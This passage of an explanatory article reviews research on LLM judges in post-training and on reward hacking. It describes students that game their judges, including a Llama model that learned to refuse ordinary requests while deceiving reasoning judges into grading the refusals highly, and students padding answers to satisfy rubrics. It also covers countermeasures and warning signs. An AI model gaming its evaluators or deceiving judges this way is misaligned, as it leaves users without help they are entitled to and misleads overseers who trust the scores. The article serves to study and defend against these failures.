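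Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a judge reverses the true order of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and five others right, while model B gets the same 80 and 15 others right. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95 and B scores 85, because each extra question a model gets right is marked wrong. The team saw a milder version with real models when they replaced the correct answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Llama 3 70B's answers. Llama was right 79% of the time, but its key scrambled the order of the top ten models.

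Other methods build the judge's errors into the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the rates at which a judge accepts good and bad answers, and allows those rates to vary between types of answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies how to find the best few items in a list. At most levels of accuracy, modelling a cheap judge's bias cost less than using a frontier judge, but only the frontier judge found all of the best items, for about $0.42. On 43% of pairs, the cheap judge's own probability for its choice was between 0.2 and 0.8, and a single stored verdict does not record that uncertainty.

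Human spot checks have errors too. In Li and colleagues' study, three trained annotators agreed with one another 78.6% of the time. A few hundred labels, with several people checking each answer, would still cost little compared with training most students, and they would show whether the judge's errors favour one recipe.

### Judges that are no longer available

Repeating an old evaluation requires the same judge, but a company can withdraw access to a closed model. AlpacaEval 2.0 used one version of GPT-4, gpt-4-1106-preview, both to judge the students' answers and to write the answers they were compared with. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down this version and two other early versions of GPT-4 in March 2026.

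The rival's answers are saved, so a new judge can still compare a student's answers with them. But the win rate isn't strictly comparable with one from 2024, because the new judge may give more weight to accuracy or less to length. The regression that corrects for length also needs refitting, since its coefficients describe the old judge's preferences. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute grades, such as MT-Bench's scores out of ten, would probably shift more than pairwise results when the judge changed.

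Li's team ran into this problem in their own study. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available by the time they tested the effect of rewriting answers, so they used Gemini 2.0. The leakage persisted, which made the finding a little more general, but they could not repeat the original measurement. If researchers publish their students' answers along with the scores, others can at least grade old and new students with the same current judge. A judge with open weights avoids the problem if someone keeps a copy of the exact version and its prompt.

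## What happens when a model is trained against its judge?

Agreement tests use a fixed set of answers, but in training the student learns to write more of whatever the judge rewards, including answers the judge rewards by mistake. A judge that is right about nearly all ordinary answers can therefore end up grading answers of a kind it mostly gets wrong. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls.

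### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people grade every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a student against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, whose scores they treated as the truth, so they could see exactly when the student stopped improving.

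The proxy's score kept rising throughout training, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d · ( α − β · log d ),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β has nothing to do with the price of moving in the training objective. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and is back at its starting level where log d = α/β. At that second point d is e times as large as at the peak, so the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. A student that keeps moving for long enough loses everything it had gained.

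The team found a similar curve for best-of-n sampling, in which the student writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The formula they chose using values of n up to 1,000 correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger student gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

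Random errors in the proxy would not cause such a fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. If the proxy scores an answer two points above average, the answer's expected true score is one point above average. The true gain is half what the proxy shows, but more optimisation still improves true quality. The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as answers become more unusual. The confident nonsense in the earlier three-answer example was an error of this kind. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues for this reason that a reward's accuracy among the highest-scoring answers determines the outcome, and its average accuracy matters much less.

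DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model for the student to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treated GPT-4's win rates as the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop the win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

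### Judges that reason and judges that don't

Gao's proxies gave a score without any reasoning. A modern judge can think at length before it gives a grade, and such judges do better on tests with fixed answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether they also do better in training. (This is a different group from the one behind the statistical survey.)

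The study, from Meta and Yale University, follows Gao's design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of its grades to train judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the grade directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and grades. The team then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding grades close to the gold judge's. This second stage mostly stopped them from producing malformed output.

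The students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all already post-trained. Each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on new prompts. The reward was the judge's probability-weighted grade, as in Lee's direct scoring. Both the training judge and the gold judge then graded the students' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, the results were much like Gao's. Most students eventually got the highest possible grade from their training judge, while their grades from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

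Students trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges got far higher grades from the gold judge. Those grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. On a chart this looks like success, because both the training judge and the much stronger gold judge gave the students excellent grades.

When the researchers inspected 100 answers from the Llama student trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary requests and mislead the judge into accepting the refusals as correct. The judge's instructions already warned against answers designed to win high grades, because the team had seen such answers in early trials. The team rewrote the instructions several times to catch this deception, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

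The same student also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's instead of grading it on its own. On the creative-writing prompts, the student scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 15.5% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is nine times the student's size. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the student scored 39.1%.

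Liu's team also trained a Llama student with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. Training took about six times as long because the judge compared every answer in a group with every other. The student learned to write answers that misled the judge about what the user had asked for, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

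The Qwen students did not reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard-V2, so the deception does not always transfer as well to a new judge. But the two successes with Llama show that a strong judge can give bad answers high grades, even if the student never trained against it. When the student trained against a non-reasoning judge, the failure was visible because the gold judge's grades fell. With reasoning judges, the training judge's grades and the gold judge's grades stayed close, and only reading the answers revealed the problem.

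### Similar judges, opposite results

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. The table gives agreement on 738 fixed examples as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Students' grades from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
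| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Very high by the end |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Very high by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, never imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, never imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, worse than with high |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |

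The judges' agreement scores barely predicted how training turned out. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet the gold judge rated the larger judge's students poorly and the reasoning judge's students well. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point. With rubrics written by the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge reached the highest agreement of all, but its students still did poorly.

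More reasoning helped. At high effort, the judge wrote about 980 tokens before each grade, compared with 200 at medium effort and 43 at low. But reasoning alone was not enough. Models trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge showed less severe reward hacking than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, but they still got worse with further training. Models trained against an unmodified Qwen3-4B improved only a little by the gold judge's grades.

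Imitating the gold judge's reasoning was essential. Liu's team infer that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning may matter more than supervision of its grades. A less encouraging explanation fits the deceptive answers better. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, probably also makes the same mistakes, so a student that learns to fool one learns to fool both. Judges trained only on grades make different mistakes, and the gold judge still marks down answers that exploit them.

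On this reading, the experiment is weak evidence that reasoning judges produce better students, because it measured student quality only with a judge that the students could deceive. It is stronger evidence that an evaluator related to the training judge can't reliably catch reward hacking. The Llama students also deceived GPT-4.1, which was not closely related to the training judge.

### Which flaws a student finds

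Every judge has flaws, and a student usually exploits only a few of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict the first one before training starts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a flawed kind of answer if the student sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Their prediction therefore multiplies the two rates:

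exposure = N · p · f,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the student's answers that are of this kind, and f is the share of them that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose (with invented rates) that the judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time but the student writes it in only 0.3% of cases. With 256 answers per step, it earns about 0.7 rewards per step. If the judge accepts another kind only 40% of the time but the student writes it in 4% of cases, that kind earns about 4.1. The student should exploit the second flaw first, although a test of the judge alone would rank the first as the greater danger.

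The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges compared its answers with the correct ones. The researchers looked for 14 known kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept. Before training, the model wrote them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the team added examples in a short SFT stage, at rates from 0.3% to 4%. This let them vary how often the model wrote each kind without changing the judge.

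Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the student wrote most often in only 2. Flaws that earned fewer than about two rewards per step never took hold in these runs, and those with higher exposure took hold sooner. In six further runs, the team planted only two kinds of answer, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the SFT examples, and predicted correctly every time.

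A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether students would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of the student's answers correctly and another graded 93.3% correctly, yet students exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted worthless answers more often, but such answers are too rare in an ordinary test to affect its score.

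Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the student had originally solved about 17% of the time. The version of GRPO in this experiment divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. With eight answers to a problem, the boost for an accepted answer is

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ),

where q is the share of the eight that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only one answer, that answer gets a boost of about 2.5. If it accepts five, each gets about 0.7. On hard problems a worthless answer is often the only one accepted, so training strengthens it far more.

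The evidence comes from one small student on one kind of task, and the control runs without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. An audit of this kind can also rule out only flaws that someone has already thought of. Nobody could have calculated the exposure of the Llama student's strategy without first thinking of that strategy, and its use rose sharply only after 700 steps or more.

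In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge a flaw. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, graded answers against rubrics, and the team added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They recorded the grade with and without the bonus, so they could see when a Qwen3-4B student model began optimizing for the bonus instead of the task.

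Hacking emerged in six of eight combinations of task and bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. The timing depended on whether the feature the judge favoured tended to appear in good answers early in training. On an instruction-following task, hacking began at step 116 for favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers than in failures, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in successful answers. Training first made the favoured words more frequent along with the good answers they appeared in, so the student soon had many chances to earn the bonus. Lyu's measure misses such changes because it uses the student's habits before training.

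Training with a biased judge sometimes did severe damage. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the student scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the clean judge and 36.1 after training with a judge that favoured self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, a student that had learned self-praise on the instruction-following task scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained student and 8.5 for the student trained with the clean judge. Arena-Hard's own judge apparently also favoured self-praise to some extent.

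### Satisfying the rubric without improving the answer

Rubrics ought to leave a judge less room for error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b to check its answers against rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later rechecked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%.

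The team looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected, weighting the criteria by importance.

| Judge in training | Subject | New credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
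| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of what the student had newly learned from GPT-4o-mini was how to get credit it hadn't earned. HealthBench gave an independent check on the students trained on medical tasks. The one trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against gpt-oss-120b improved to the end. Larger students, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini in the same way as the small one.

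Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was on the right topic without making the required point. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training or between subjects, which suggests that these weaknesses come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one particular model.

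The good results with gpt-oss-120b seem to conflict with Liu's, since Liu's student fooled the same model. But the two tasks differed, and a judge that checks criteria one at a time may be harder to fool than one that gives an overall grade. The length of training may also matter, since Liu's students found their winning strategy after 700 to 1,000 steps, while Mahmoud's medical runs had reached only about step 450 when the team compared them on HealthBench.

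Even a perfect checker would not fix faults in the rubric itself. When strong judges compared the model trained against the better judge with the original model, those that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that judged without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers met more of the rubric's criteria but had become less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria reward an answer for containing something, so a longer answer that makes more claims has more chances to score. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational.

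*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a further problem with adding up the criteria. A student can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones. In the leaf rubric earlier, an answer that never mentions the green pigment breaking down could still get a reward of 0.58 by meeting every other criterion. The paper considers grouping criteria so that an answer gets no credit for any criterion in a group unless it meets them all. This stops the student from making up for a missed criterion with easier ones in the same group, but only if the rubric includes the criterion that matters.

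### Restraining the student

Most recipes rely on the KL penalty to restrain the student, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Gao's experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the student had moved, regardless of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the student stop earlier on the same curve, as ending the run early would have done. Liu's team tried four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the Llama student and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the gold judge's grades collapsed every time.

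Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the penalty did help, and that another restraint helped more. Gradient regularisation is based on the idea that reward hacking often leads to narrow peaks, where small changes to the student would cause a large drop in reward. If similar answers really are about equally good, a reward that changes sharply between them must be wrong about some of them. The method therefore prefers broad, flat regions. It maximises

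E[ r(y) ] − γ · ‖∇E[ r(y) ]‖²,

where the second term is the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how steeply the reward changes as the student's parameters change, and γ sets the weight of this term. The student may move as far as it likes from its starting point as long as it avoids steep regions. The extra calculation is cheap, because most of the time in training goes into writing the answers.

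The clearest test used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which saw the correct answer to each problem. For comparison, the team also trained students with a program that checked the final answer. The table shows the students' true accuracy.

| Student and source of reward | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
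| Qwen2.5-0.5B, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty or gradient regularisation, the larger student lost almost all its ability to solve the problems while its judge's grades went up. It had learned to add superfluous formatting that caused the judge to misgrade its answers. The KL penalty prevented this, though it held the smaller student back when a reliable program supplied the reward. Gradient regularisation did best in every comparison, but even then a student trained with the judge never did as well as one trained with the program.

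Several differences in set-up could explain why the penalty worked here and not for Liu. Ackermann's team tuned the strength of each restraint for each model, while Liu's tried four weights on one student. The weights are also hard to compare. Liu's version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so small differences in grade can affect the student as much as large ones. Ackermann's version skips this step, so grades have less effect once all the answers score similarly, and the same penalty then counts for more. Liu's runs were also long, at up to 1,200 steps. If a penalty mainly slows the student down, it will seem to prevent a collapse that would appear in a longer run.

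Slowing down may not be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, students learned from reward models trained on GPT-4.1-nano's preferences, and the team used early stopping for every method. A 3-billion-parameter student won 26.3% of its comparisons before training. After training, it won 44.2% without restraint, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation, so both methods gave some benefit beyond early stopping. GPT-4.1-nano also judged the comparisons, so these figures do not show whether people would agree.

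Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the KL penalty's reference point to the current student at regular intervals. In theory, this is equivalent to using a weaker penalty from the start, as with the repeated rounds of training in the three-answer example, but no fixed penalty did as well in practice. On Reddit summaries, resets raised a Pythia 1B student's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold reward model. The reward model also became more accurate on the student's answers late in each interval, as the gradient shrank. They take this as support for their theory, because two students with the same ideal solution on paper can still settle in regions where the reward differs in reliability.

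Gradient regularisation steers the student away from steep errors in the reward, but its inventors acknowledge that it could steer the student towards a broad region where the judge is consistently wrong. They saw no such case in their experiments. The deception by Liu's Llama student may be one, since a single strategy worked on almost any prompt and small changes to it might not have affected the reward. The theory also assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete, so the case for the method rests on experiments with students of at most 3 billion parameters.

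### Repairing the judge

Developers can also change the judge. Giving it the correct answers helps with ordinary mistakes but doesn't make it safe to train against. The judges in both Lyu's and Ackermann's experiments had the correct answers, and students still learned to get their approval without solving the problems. Where the task allows it, a program that compares the student's final answer with the correct one is much harder to fool.

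A student can still exploit a judge after one of the judge's flaws is patched. Lyu's team repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer. In two of them, the rule blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often, but the student had been using a different kind and used it again. In the other two, the rule blocked the kind the student had originally used. The student found another, and the patch delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Some judges have far fewer flaws. xVerify, which has only half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 kinds of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no student exploited it. The much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one kind on 85%.

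Several groups have proposed repairs for rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and fixes them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the student can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the student, because a fixed rubric stops separating good answers from bad ones as the student changes. All three could make a rubric harder to exploit, but none of them removes a mistake that the judge makes on every criterion, such as giving credit for what an answer only implies.

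Retraining the judge on verdicts about the student's latest answers addresses over-optimisation more directly. *EvoRS* (2026) makes the related point that developers should measure a reward's reliability on the answers the student writes during training. But new verdicts help only if the grader can recognise the new faults. If Liu's team had asked gpt-oss-120b to grade the Llama student's deceptive answers and retrained the judge on those grades, the judge would have learned to give such answers top marks.

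### Stopping in time

If the true score rises before it falls, the simplest defence is to stop training near the peak, but the training judge's scores can't show where the peak is. In all four of Mahmoud's main runs, the training judge's reward was at or near its highest at the last checkpoint, while the panel's scores for the students of GPT-4o-mini had peaked midway. Developers need a second evaluator and should choose a checkpoint by its scores alone. *Rubric Dropout* evaluates the model every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family, on prompts unlike those in training, and tracks how often the training judge gives credit when the stronger judge doesn't.

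How far a student can safely move from its starting model also depends on how much data the reward was fitted to. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that a proxy fitted to more comparisons should allow a larger KL divergence before the true score starts to fall. A KL limit that worked for one dataset may therefore be too loose for a smaller one.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the student's prompt and have it write some answers. They then calculate

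gap = average of [ log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric) ],

per token, where the first term is the log-probability of the same answer without the rubric in the prompt. The gap is normally negative, and it shrinks towards zero as the student learns to write unprompted what it would have written with the rubric in front of it. Once the student is mainly learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, there is no reason for the gap to keep shrinking.

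In the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores over the course of training at between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap levelled off or reversed midway through training, while the judge's own reward kept rising. The gap doesn't reveal faults in the rubric, because a student that has fully absorbed a bad rubric has a gap of zero.

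Any automatic evaluator can fail in the way that gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did. In Liu's experiment, early stopping on either model's verdict could have selected a deceptive checkpoint. A judge from another model family lowers this risk but does not remove it, and a program that checks facts or final answers lowers it further where one exists. For other tasks, someone has to read a sample of the answers, especially after grades jump suddenly.
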